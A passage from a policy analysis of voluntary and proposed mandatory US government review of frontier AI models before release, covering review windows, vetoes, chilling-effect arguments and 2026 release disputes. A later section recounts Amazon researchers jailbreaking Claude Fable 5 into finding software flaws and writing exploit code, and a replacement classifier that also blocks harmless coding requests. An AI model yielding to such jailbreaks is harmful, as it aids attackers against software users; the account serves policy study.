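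| Hassabis | Benchmark scores | Counted back from release | Up to 30 days | Release, in the voluntary stage | Industry-funded body | At first |
| Warner bill | Frontier models | Counted back from market entry | At least 21 days | Release | NSA | No |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | — | — | 30 days | — | NSA | No |
| Romney bill | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus type of model | Acceptance of notice | Up to 90 days | Not specified | Commerce Department | No |
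| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ operations | Not specified | None | Not specified | Energy Department | No |
| Cantwell framework | Models capable of catastrophic harm | — | — | — | Independent auditors | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer's revenue and resources | — | — | — | Licensed assessors | No |
| Anthropic draft | Largest developers | — | — | — | Registered evaluators; a judge decides | No |
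| EU AI Act | Computing threshold | Not applicable | None | Not applicable | No prior approval | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Frontier models | Not applicable | None | Not applicable | No prior approval | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Frontier models | Not applicable | None | Not applicable | Outside auditors | No |

### How the drafters chose their numbers

Ball and Frazier come closest to giving a reason for the length of their review period. They chose one they thought developers might accept, because no company wants news reports that it skipped federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks. In their example, a model with notable hacking skills is released days before the November elections. The losing side could blame it for an attack on the voting systems, and officials who had never tested the model would find the claim hard to dismiss. The example explains why a developer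 might agree to some delay, but it supports two weeks as well as it supports four.

Hassabis gives no reason for 30 days. Trump's June order had set the same limit six weeks earlier, so Hassabis may have adopted that figure. PolicyRisk's summary of the Warner bill gives no reason for 21 days either.

The Romney bill explains at length why advanced models might be dangerous, but not why officials would need 90 days. It allows 90 days each for a first review, a second review of a repaired model and an appeal to the Secretary. These tasks require different amounts of work, and a second review should usually be quicker because officials already know the model. Using the same limit for all three suggests that the drafters picked a conventional period without estimating how long each task would take. The bill would have required annual figures on the number and outcomes of reviews, but not on their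 length, so Congress might not have learned whether the limit was too long.

None of these texts cites a record of how long tests take, so a designer who copies the length of one of their review windows is copying a guess about what people will tolerate.

### A short window with a veto or a long one without

A veto changes how a window affects the release date. The table uses the earlier example of a developer with 45 days of its own work left, all of which it can do while officials test. It assumes that any serious problem takes 30 days to repair after the window closes, and that a refused model needs a second review as long as the first. It leaves out the time officials take to send their notices.

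| Design | Added delay if officials find nothing | Added delay if they find one serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days, with a veto | 0 days | 27 days |
| 90 days, no veto | 45 days | 75 days with repairs, 45 without |
| 90 days, with a veto | 45 days | 165 days |

On these assumptions, the short window with a veto delays release less than the long window without one, even for a developer whose model officials refuse once. The long window delays every developer in this position by 45 days, including those with safe models.

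The comparison changes if the developer can't fix the problem, for example because the model is generally good at hacking. Officials might then refuse release until defenders had caught up. If they refused one model in four, for 180 days each, the average delay would be 45 days, the same as under the long window. But a refused model's developer would bear the full 180 days, without knowing beforehand that it would be refused. Many developers would prefer a certain delay of 45 days that they could plan around.

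A veto also makes testers' mistakes more harmful. If testers without a veto wrongly report that a model is dangerous, the developer can explain the error and release on time, whereas a veto keeps the model off the market until someone corrects the error. A short deadline makes such errors more likely, because officials who have not finished by day 21 may block the model as a precaution. They have even more reason to do so if release is automatic when the window closes. A short window with a veto therefore needs tests that are ready in advance and reliable enough to justify blocking a release.

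Officials who can refuse a release may also use that power to bargain over something else. The Romney bill limits this by tying a ban to named risks and requiring an explanation. Anthropic's draft goes further and leaves the decision to a judge. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, argues for mandatory review in *Check Before Launch*, and says decisions to block or release a model should be time-bound and as reversible as possible. It says it does not want to give the government a standing veto, and argues that the government already has one in practice.

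Whether a government needs a veto or only time with the model before release depends on what the review is for. Defenders who need to patch their systems benefit from early access, and a veto adds little if the developer is willing to wait. A government that fears a developer will ignore a serious finding needs some power to stop the release, which extra weeks of testing don't provide. One way to combine the two would be a 21-day or 30-day window, after which release goes ahead unless officials issue a refusal with written reasons. The refusal could lapse after a further 30 days unless a judge extended it, so officials would have to justify a longer delay to someone outside the agency.

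## The argument that voluntary review deters development

The June order gives officials no power to block a release, and developers are free to ignore the scheme. Critics still argue that it will leave the country with fewer good models, or with the same models later. They are describing a chilling effect, in which people avoid a lawful activity because they fear the consequences of official attention.

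The administration accepts that government review can deter development. In June, the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models, on the grounds that doing so "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The dispute is therefore about whether voluntary review of a few models does the same harm on a smaller scale.

### Four premises

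The argument runs as follows:

1. Refusing review has a cost, such as lost government contracts or official hostility.
2. Taking part has a cost, such as a later launch or a leaked secret.
3. Developers foresee both costs when they decide what to build and when to release it.
4. For some models, the cheaper option still costs enough to change the decision.

If all four are true, developers will delay some models, weaken others and never build a few, although the government has forbidden nothing.

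A developer can choose whichever option costs it less, so:

**cost of the scheme to a developer = the smaller of (cost of taking part) and (cost of refusing)**

If a developer can refuse review without disadvantage, the scheme doesn't burden it, even if the review is slow or leaks information. The scheme also doesn't burden a developer if taking part has no disadvantages. Critics therefore need both of the first two premises, and a defender of the scheme has to refute only one. The disclaimer in Section 3(c) of the order doesn't settle the matter, because it rules out a legal requirement but doesn't remove the other disadvantages of refusing.

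Suppose a company expects a model to earn $50 million more than it costs to build. Review would cost the company $60 million in lost sales and staff time. Refusing would create a 4% chance of losing $2 billion in government business, an expected cost of $80 million. Review is the cheaper option, but it turns the expected profit into an expected loss of $10 million, so the company drops the model. If the expected cost of refusing were only $20 million, the company would refuse review and build the model. The company would build a model with an expected profit of $1 billion in either case.

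The example suggests that cancellation is most likely for marginal projects. The June order covers only the models with the strongest hacking skills, and most of those are flagships too important for their developers to cancel, so delay is more plausible. A company just below the threshold might limit a model's hacking skill to avoid review.

Taking part can also bring benefits, including expert testing at public expense and some protection from blame if an attack follows the launch. The second premise is true only if the drawbacks outweigh these benefits.

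### The legal origin of the phrase

American judges developed the idea of a chilling effect in free speech cases. In 1952 Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a loyalty oath for state employees in Oklahoma would tend to "chill" the independence of teachers. In *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), the Supreme Court applied the phrase "chilling effect" to threats of prosecution against a civil rights group in Louisiana. The Court reasoned that such threats could silence people even if the prosecutions eventually failed.

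The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the standard analysis of the chilling effect in a 1978 article, *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. He noted that courts make mistakes and that even a defendant who wins has to pay for a defence. A rule against unlawful speech therefore also deters some lawful speech, because people can't be sure a court will recognise it as lawful. Loosening the rule allows more unlawful speech. Schauer argued that the Constitution makes wrongful silencing the worse error, so courts should design rules that err on the side of speech.

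He also distinguished benign chilling effects, in which a law discourages people from doing what it properly forbids, from invidious ones, in which it discourages protected activity. The objection therefore depends on what a review deters as well as whether it deters anything.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) is the closest precedent for informal pressure. Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban a book, but it sent a wholesaler lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. The wholesaler stopped taking orders for the listed books and returned unsold copies. Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, but the Supreme Court looked at how the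 system worked in practice and held that it was unconstitutional censorship.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned when government persuasion becomes coercion. The National Rifle Association, the largest American gun lobby, alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to suppress someone's views. The Court considered the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences.

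### From speech to model release

These cases support critics of voluntary review in one respect, because they show that an official with no formal power over an activity can still control it through power over something else. The Rhode Island commission was backed by the police, and the federal government has contracts and export controls. An official who told a developer that its export licences would go more smoothly after a test would be acting much like the regulator in *Vullo*. The order's invitation to take part contains no such threat.

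It is less clear whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Model weights are harder to classify because no person can read them. The case for protecting a model's output is stronger, and pressure to change a chatbot's political answers would resemble *Vullo* much more than pressure to submit it to a hacking test.

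Schauer's reason for favouring speech also applies poorly to AI models. He could treat wrongful silencing as the worse error because the Constitution gives speech special protection. A model that helps criminals shut down a hospital harms people who had no part in the decision to release it. No constitutional rule makes wrongly delaying a model worse than that, so the two harms have to be compared.

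Developers also have more reason than a book wholesaler to resist pressure. The wholesaler earned little from any single title, so he lost little by giving in. A leading AI company has billions of dollars at stake in a flagship model and can afford a long lawsuit. A small developer, or a cloud company that hosts other people's models, is closer to the wholesaler's position. And the Rhode Island officials wanted the books off the shelves, whereas the June order assumes that the developer will release the model after review.

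### Delay against rivals and China

David Sacks is the best-known advocate of the argument that review would cause delay. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports, citing a senior White House official and another person, that Sacks told Trump in May that companies were already cooperating and that federal review before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Sacks did not respond to the reporters' request for comment. One of their sources said that some other industry leaders also opposed the order. However, The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Elon Musk denied having killed it.

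Sacks made a similar case in public the week after the signing, but against an "FDA for AI" rather than the voluntary 30-day window, which he had by then endorsed. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

On his estimate, a 30-day delay would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the American lead, and a 90-day delay between a third and a half. A review delays release by its full length only if the developer has no other work left to do before release. The government also gets the model earlier than it otherwise would, which matters if the race is partly military.

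Sacks's reported argument also contains a tension. If companies were already cooperating, they already faced some of the delay, and the order would add only any time its window required beyond the existing tests.

A fixed deadline with release by default would limit the damage. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November, includes a version of this term, although its review is compulsory. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that a developer could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. If the government met the deadline, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model.

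The deadline in a voluntary scheme would have to cover more than testing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out in June that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government to give its views on trusted partners. Officials could limit testing to 30 days and still delay a model at either step. A complete rule would treat the model as not covered if the NSA did not answer within, say, a week, and would let the developer's choice of partners stand if nobody objected in time.

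A time limit on review would reduce safety because some models, usually the most complicated ones, would be released before officials had finished testing them. A developer might also benefit from answering testers' questions slowly. Starting the clock only when testers have working access, and pausing it while they wait for the developer, would remove most of that incentive.

### Fear of leaks

Ropes & Gray lists intellectual property and competitive risk during the 30-day window among its main concerns for developers. A leak could expose their model weights or trade secrets.

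The fear of a leak is more likely to keep a developer out of the review than to stop it from building a model. It deters development only when refusing review would also do the company serious harm, because the company must then either risk a leak or give up the project. One person who spoke to Cai and colleagues said that industry officials had wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews, which suggests that companies distrusted some agencies more than others. Companies may have thought that the intelligence agencies were better at keeping secrets than the Commerce Department.

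Existing law offers some protection. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority, but it does not compensate the company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing data that it had promised by law to keep confidential. A developer with a firm promise of confidentiality could try a similar claim, although the June order itself creates no enforceable rights. No court has applied the case to an AI model.

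A clearer term would require the government to pay an agreed sum if a leak came from its systems. Federal agencies generally can't promise unlimited compensation without authority from Congress, so the contract would need a cap or new legislation. The weights of a leading model could be worth far more than any cap an agency would accept. The company would also have to prove where the leak came from, which is difficult when its own staff and partners also have access to the weights, though detailed logs on both sides would help.

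Liability would make officials more cautious about whom they let in, and they might leave out a power-grid engineer who could recognise a dangerous result. The liability term should therefore allow a modest number of outside specialists and, like the nondisclosure agreement, exempt warnings about flaws in other people's software.

### Uncertainty about a secret standard

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the June order "a step in the right direction" but worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen, according to PBS. A later Cato Institute article, published after the summer's restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, was much more hostile. It said nobody knew what had made those models too dangerous to release or "what would make them safe enough to release".

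Ropes & Gray adds that a classified standard does not go through the public notice and comment that federal standards usually do. In June, Dean Ball raised the more practical problem that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so the researchers training a model may not be allowed to know whether the scheme covers it.

People who don't oppose regulation also make this complaint. Stan reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September asking for the framework to be published. The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

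These critics describe two uncertainties. A developer may not know whether its model is covered or what test result would satisfy officials. The order sets no pass mark and leaves the release decision to the developer, so the second uncertainty matters only if officials pressure companies whose results they dislike.

A developer can resolve the first uncertainty by asking the NSA, though the answer may come late. By Schauer's reasoning, a developer that doesn't know where the threshold is will stay well below it. With AI models this would be expensive, because the skills a model needs to break into software largely overlap with the programming skills that customers pay for. A leading developer would probably lose more by weakening its model than by submitting it. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to make large companies submit too many models, while a company near the threshold, with little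 experience of classified work, has more reason to keep its model below the threshold.

Publishing the criteria would reduce both problems. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's who supported the order, suggested a way to do this without revealing the test. The NSA would keep its questions private but let anyone submit a model through a portal and get a score. Developers could then see how their models scored long before launch.

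Such a portal would also help developers game the test. A company could submit version after version until one scored just under the threshold but kept most of its ability to do harm. Publishing a description of the threshold carries some of the same risk. Officials could limit how many versions a company submits and change the questions regularly, but developers could still learn where the threshold is.

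### Retaliation against those who refuse

The Cato Institute goes further than other critics, calling the system "a licensing system in disguise" and predicting that companies that do not submit to the tests "will likely face retaliatory action from the government". Its main evidence is the export controls that the government placed on Anthropic's newest models ten days after Trump signed the order. It also mentions the government's power to designate a company a supply-chain risk, which the government used on Anthropic earlier in the year.

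The evidence only partly fits the prediction. The same article says that Anthropic had worked with officials to test the model and believed they had found it safe, but the controls came anyway. The episode is better evidence that taking part doesn't protect a company than that refusing brings punishment. This still supports the chilling-effect argument, because if the government may act against a company whether or not it submits to review, releasing a powerful model is risky either way.

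Some of the pressure to accept review comes from outside the government. Ropes & Gray expects companies that decline review to face "informal pressure or reputational risk", particularly once their competitors take part. A bank that prefers a tested model is making an ordinary choice about what to buy. The cases on coercion would not help a developer that lost customers this way, and there is no good reason for a scheme to prevent such losses.

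Some officials had wanted to make review a condition of federal contracts. The signed order doesn't do this, but it doesn't prohibit it either. Section 5 of the White House text preserves all the authority that agencies have under other laws, so every other means of pressure remains available to them.

This gap would narrow if contracting officers were banned from rejecting a bid, or scoring it lower, because the company had declined a review. To be effective, the ban would have to cover export controls and supply-chain designations too, since an agency that can't withhold a contract may be able to use them to penalize the company more harshly. Companies would also need a right to sue, which only Congress could create. Motives are hard to prove, so the law could require officials to give written reasons for any action they take against a developer within, for example, a year of its refusal.

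The ban would deprive the government of its strongest peaceful means of persuading a reluctant company. If the drafters wrote it too broadly, it could also have the absurd result of stopping agencies from testing what they buy. The Pentagon has good reason to test a model before connecting it to military networks, and it should be free to reject one that the seller won't let it examine. A sensible ban would let agencies require tests of the product they are buying, but would not let them penalise the company for refusing a review of a different model.

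Political control of testing could also make officials too lenient. The Associated Press reports that some critics of CAISI's new ties to the White House fear officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry. A rule requiring written reasons would help against both kinds of abuse.

### When review becomes licensing

Critics who call the review "de facto licensing" often make two claims at once, that developers can't in practice refuse it and that they can't release a model until officials are satisfied. The review amounts to licensing only if both are true. If developers have to submit their models but can release them whatever the result, the review is a compulsory inspection, which is a smaller burden than a licence.

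The evidence so far supports the second claim more than the order's text would suggest. Officials reportedly blocked wider access to Mythos before the order, and the export controls on Anthropic's later models took effect after it. In both cases, officials used other powers, or influence whose legal basis is unclear, rather than the voluntary window. If a licensing system exists in practice, it seems to operate alongside the June order more than through it, and repealing the order would not end it.

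The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that the informal system is in some ways worse than a formal one. It dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs and thinks that approach is unsuitable for AI. But it notes that regulators under a system established by Congress would have to give public reasons, tie their decisions to specific risks and allow appeals. Cato therefore asks Congress to pass a law with narrow criteria and limits on the regulators. Many supporters of regulation also think Congress should write the rules, though they would want different ones.

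### A later government makes it mandatory

According to Cai and colleagues, Sacks also worried that the scheme would not stay voluntary. Kahn adds that Sacks thought a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Two weeks before the planned signing, Loesel had argued more generally that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked". He expected the conditions for approval to spread from hacking safeguards to the model's opinions on federal policy. However, he was criticising a plan for mandatory government approval rather than voluntary testing.

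Others accepted the order with the same reservation. The Association for Competitive Technology's *Reinforces Need for Congressional Action on Comprehensive Framework* (2026) acknowledges the order's attempt to keep review voluntary and expresses hope that it will stay voluntary. RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) supports "truly voluntary collaboration" on cybersecurity but warns against letting officials turn the order into "a de facto regulatory measure" as they carry it out.

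A voluntary scheme can also become mandatory in practice without a new law. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) observes that courts and regulators often use voluntary standards as a guide to reasonable conduct. After an attack, a victim's lawyer could argue that a careful developer would have used the federal review. Taking part would not guarantee a defence either, because the order has no safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they follow a set procedure.

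The separate accord that six companies signed in September shows a milder version of the same process. By December, its general promises had dates attached. According to CNA, the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. No law requires this, but a company that missed the date would now be expected to explain why.

The fear of a later mandate has a good answer, because a later government would still need authority from Congress to require review, and Congress doesn't need a voluntary scheme before it acts. Steve Bannon and his allies asked for mandatory testing before Trump had signed anything. A serious attack would increase that demand whether or not a scheme existed. It is also unclear how much a possible future law affects decisions now. A model due for release in six months will probably be on sale before Congress acts. The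 risk matters more for investments that take many years to pay off, such as data centres.

The reply removes only part of the concern. A working benchmark, trained staff and cleared facilities make a mandate easier to introduce, and legislators can point to them as proof that review is practical. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill, for example, reuses the order's testing agency and its 30-day period.

A sunset clause would end the scheme on a set date unless someone renewed it. If the date were two years away, officials would have to show by then what the reviews had found and cost. The clause would have little effect in an executive order, because a President can extend or replace an order at any time. In a statute, it would require Congress to vote again to keep the scheme. A sunset clause would not prevent courts from treating review as normal practice, so developers might also want a rule that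 refusing review is not in itself evidence of negligence.

If the scheme has an expiry date, skilled testers may leave as it approaches, and developers might hold back a risky model until the scheme lapses. Congress could also let the scheme lapse through inaction, even if most members want to keep it. A rule on negligence would protect careless companies as well as careful ones, and would remove one of the few reasons a reluctant developer has to take part.

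### The case for review despite some deterrence

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that critics tend to compare a voluntary scheme with the wrong alternative, a world in which the government leaves developers alone. In May 2026, officials were already getting access to models and intervening in their release. Quoting Dean Ball, Frazier and Rozenshtein call this system "opaque and essentially lawless", with terms that change from case to case. Developers cannot plan for an unexpected phone call from the White House the way they can for a 30-day window.

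They also think that a lack of review could deter customers. Large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use a new model if they can't tell what risks it brings. They don't estimate how common this is, but it is also a chilling effect, and a trusted review could reduce it. Finally, they warn that after an attack, a government with no established review process would improvise one under pressure and probably go too far.

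Ball, by contrast, considered the signed order a mistake, though not a huge one, because it prepared the way for licensing. He agrees with Frazier and Rozenshtein about the faults of the informal system, but disagrees with them about whether a written scheme restrains officials or gives them better tools. The June export controls suggest that a written scheme alone does not restrain officials. A scheme with deadlines, published criteria and a right to sue might, but the June order has none of these.

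*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, published in Just Security, makes a different criticism. It argues that the order builds what a mandatory system would need, above all a way to measure when a model's hacking skill becomes dangerous, but fails to make the review binding. The companies that cooperate today may stop, and a reckless developer can refuse from the start. The article therefore favors the move to mandatory review that Sacks feared. It mistakes the disclaimer of mandatory licensing for a June addition, but this doesn't affect its main point.

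People who hold this view see some deterrence as the purpose of review. They think review has worked if a company, because it expects a test, fixes its safeguards before launch or withholds a model that would help criminals more than anyone else. In Schauer's terms, this chilling effect is benign.

But a voluntary scheme is badly suited to that kind of deterrence. Companies with large government contracts and a reputation for safety have the most to lose by refusing, so they take part, while a careless company with no federal business can decline. The burden of review therefore falls mainly on the developers whose models worry officials least. Mandatory review would spread the burden more evenly, but it would also expose every developer to officials' mistakes and misuse of power.

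### What evidence could settle

Courts have been sceptical of people who claim a chilling effect without showing what it did to them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilians because the plaintiffs claimed only that they felt deterred and did not show a specific harm or the threat of one. Policymakers aren't bound by that rule, but all four premises of the argument against voluntary review are factual claims that evidence could support or weaken.

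| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing has a cost | Officials act against developers that declined review, with no other good reason | Developers decline and keep their contracts and export licences |
| Taking part has a net cost | Developers move launch dates because of a review, or secrets leak | Reviews end before developers are ready to launch |
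| Developers foresee the costs | Planning documents from before a decision discuss review | Companies mention review only afterwards, to explain a late product |
| Some models come late, weaker or never | Unusually few models score just above the threshold | Scores show no gap at the threshold |

The last premise is the hardest to test because models that were never built leave no record. If developers were weakening models to avoid review, many models might score just below the threshold and few just above it. Only officials could look for this pattern while the threshold stays secret, and they would need far more models than the handful that companies release each year. Public release dates are easier to study, but they don't show why a launch was delayed.

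The conclusion that voluntary review is a bad idea also requires the premise that the lost or delayed models would have done more good than the review does. Like the others, this premise depends on evidence, but it also depends on how much risk people will accept. Someone who thinks preventing one attack on a hospital is worth delaying ten harmless models by a month could accept the other four premises and still support the review.

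## What happened to model releases after the June 2026 order

By the end of June 2026, the government had forced two of Anthropic's models offline and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back from the public. It didn't use the voluntary scheme for either, because the agencies didn't finish its framework until August. The table lists the four models whose release is known to have involved officials.

| Model | Dates | What the government used | Time lost | Developer's account |
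|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Released 9 June, offline 12 June, back 1 July | Export controls | 19 days, after release | Officials approved the launch, and the flaw was minor |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released to partners 9 June, offline 12 June, partly back from 26 June | Export controls | At least 14 days, after release | Same |
| GPT-5.6 | Restricted preview in late June, public release 9 July | A request | Up to about two weeks | Such reviews were not sustainable |
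| GPT-6 Astra | Release began 3 September | Voluntary review | Unknown | The review was "productive" |

OpenAI promised to take part in the scheme almost at once, as Dent (2026) reported on 5 June in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. This was a small commitment for the company because it had supported the May draft, CAISI was already testing its models, and the agencies had until 1 August to decide what taking part would involve.

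### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says officials explicitly approved the release.

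On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards with specially written prompts. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Accounts of the next day conflict. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". The export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

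The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether officials could reach anyone in charge at the company. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denies this and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A written procedure could have named a contact and set a deadline for replying, but none existed yet.

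*Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) notes that the government relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These rules let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreign citizen access inside the United States can also count as an export, so even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The company couldn't check every customer's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. A law firm's note on Mondaq, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

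Anthropic complied but disputed how serious the flaw was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model the company tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic argued that if recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks became the general rule, it would stop all frontier developers from releasing new models.

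An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard was perfect, but it says this is true of every developer's safeguards. The government has not published technical evidence for its position, and Anthropic made its comparison itself. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and later safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly, although Anthropic doesn't say whether they formed that view before or after the controls.

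There was no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak justifies action, but Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Government reviewers could also use such a scale to decide which findings a developer must fix before release.

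Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he sent a letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. On 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the department lifted the controls on both models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

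Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Government action therefore made Fable 5 temporarily unavailable and then somewhat less useful.

Fable 5 was already on sale before its 19 days offline, so they did not strictly delay its release, but the commercial loss is similar to that from a delay. If a company has about 120 days to recover a model's training cost before competitors catch up, 19 days offline take up 16% of that time.

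### Was Anthropic punished for refusing?

Critics of voluntary review can point out that the controls came within hours of Anthropic refusing officials' request to withdraw Fable. David Sacks gave a similar account on X, saying that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused (Fortune, 2026). The official cited by Fox Business added that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough given the expectations set before the launch. If those expectations came from the testing, officials were treating a voluntary review as if it had created obligations.

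The case can also be read as having little to do with voluntary review. Officials used a separate legal power against a model that was already on sale, after a warning from another company. They could have done so even if Trump had never signed the June order. Anthropic had not refused to be tested. Sacks also rejected suggestions that the case was linked to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

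The second reading is more accurate about the law, but the two powers did not stay separate in practice. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to work beside government testers and computing power for their tests. Anthropic might have offered the same terms anyway, since it describes part of this as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation and wants binding rules for all frontier developers. But a company trying to get its best product back on sale would find it hard to refuse a request for access.

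For other developers, the episode is good evidence that refusing to withdraw a released model can have serious consequences. The consequences of refusing a pre-release review are still unknown, because no leading developer has publicly done so since June.

### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Selected organisations had the model for about two weeks before OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Officials have not publicly cited any legal power for the request. OpenAI agreed while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in force. Its executives almost certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic after it refused the government, but that doesn't prove OpenAI acted out of fear.

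By 27 June, Axios was reporting that OpenAI considered the government's reviews of its model unsustainable. OpenAI had promised three weeks earlier to take part in this kind of cooperation, so its complaint was probably more about how officials ran the reviews than about the idea of review.

The delay was at most two weeks, because OpenAI might have held a short preview anyway, as it had already offered GPT-5.5 through a trusted access programme. The wait also came during the partner period, which the June order doesn't limit, so a developer could keep to a 30-day review window and still be delayed by weeks.

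### The August framework

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic questions companies still couldn't answer, including how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House presented it to companies the next day.

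Reports differ on how much the developers had seen by then. Semafor wrote on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Constantin reported on 3 August that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Both reports could be right if the companies saw an early version but not the final one. The difference matters because the June order directed the agencies to work with developers on the framework.

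Constantin also reports that only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, so the White House could publish the framework itself without declassifying anything. It had not done so by 10 September, when CBS News reported that there was no duty to disclose the results of a review or even that a company had taken part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked for the framework to be published that month in the joint letter from organisations on the left and right. There is no sign that the White House has published it since.

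Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that people who can't see the rules will suspect favouritism when officials approve a model and political motives when they don't. How much the secrecy matters depends on the review's purpose. Officials can use an undisclosed review to patch government networks before a launch, but it can't help a hospital choose between two models, because nobody has to reveal that the review took place.

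CAISI also suddenly stopped publishing its AI safety reports, and in August Congress began asking why, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story carried in Spanish by América TeVé. The centre had hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months.

### GPT-6 Astra and the developers' own pauses

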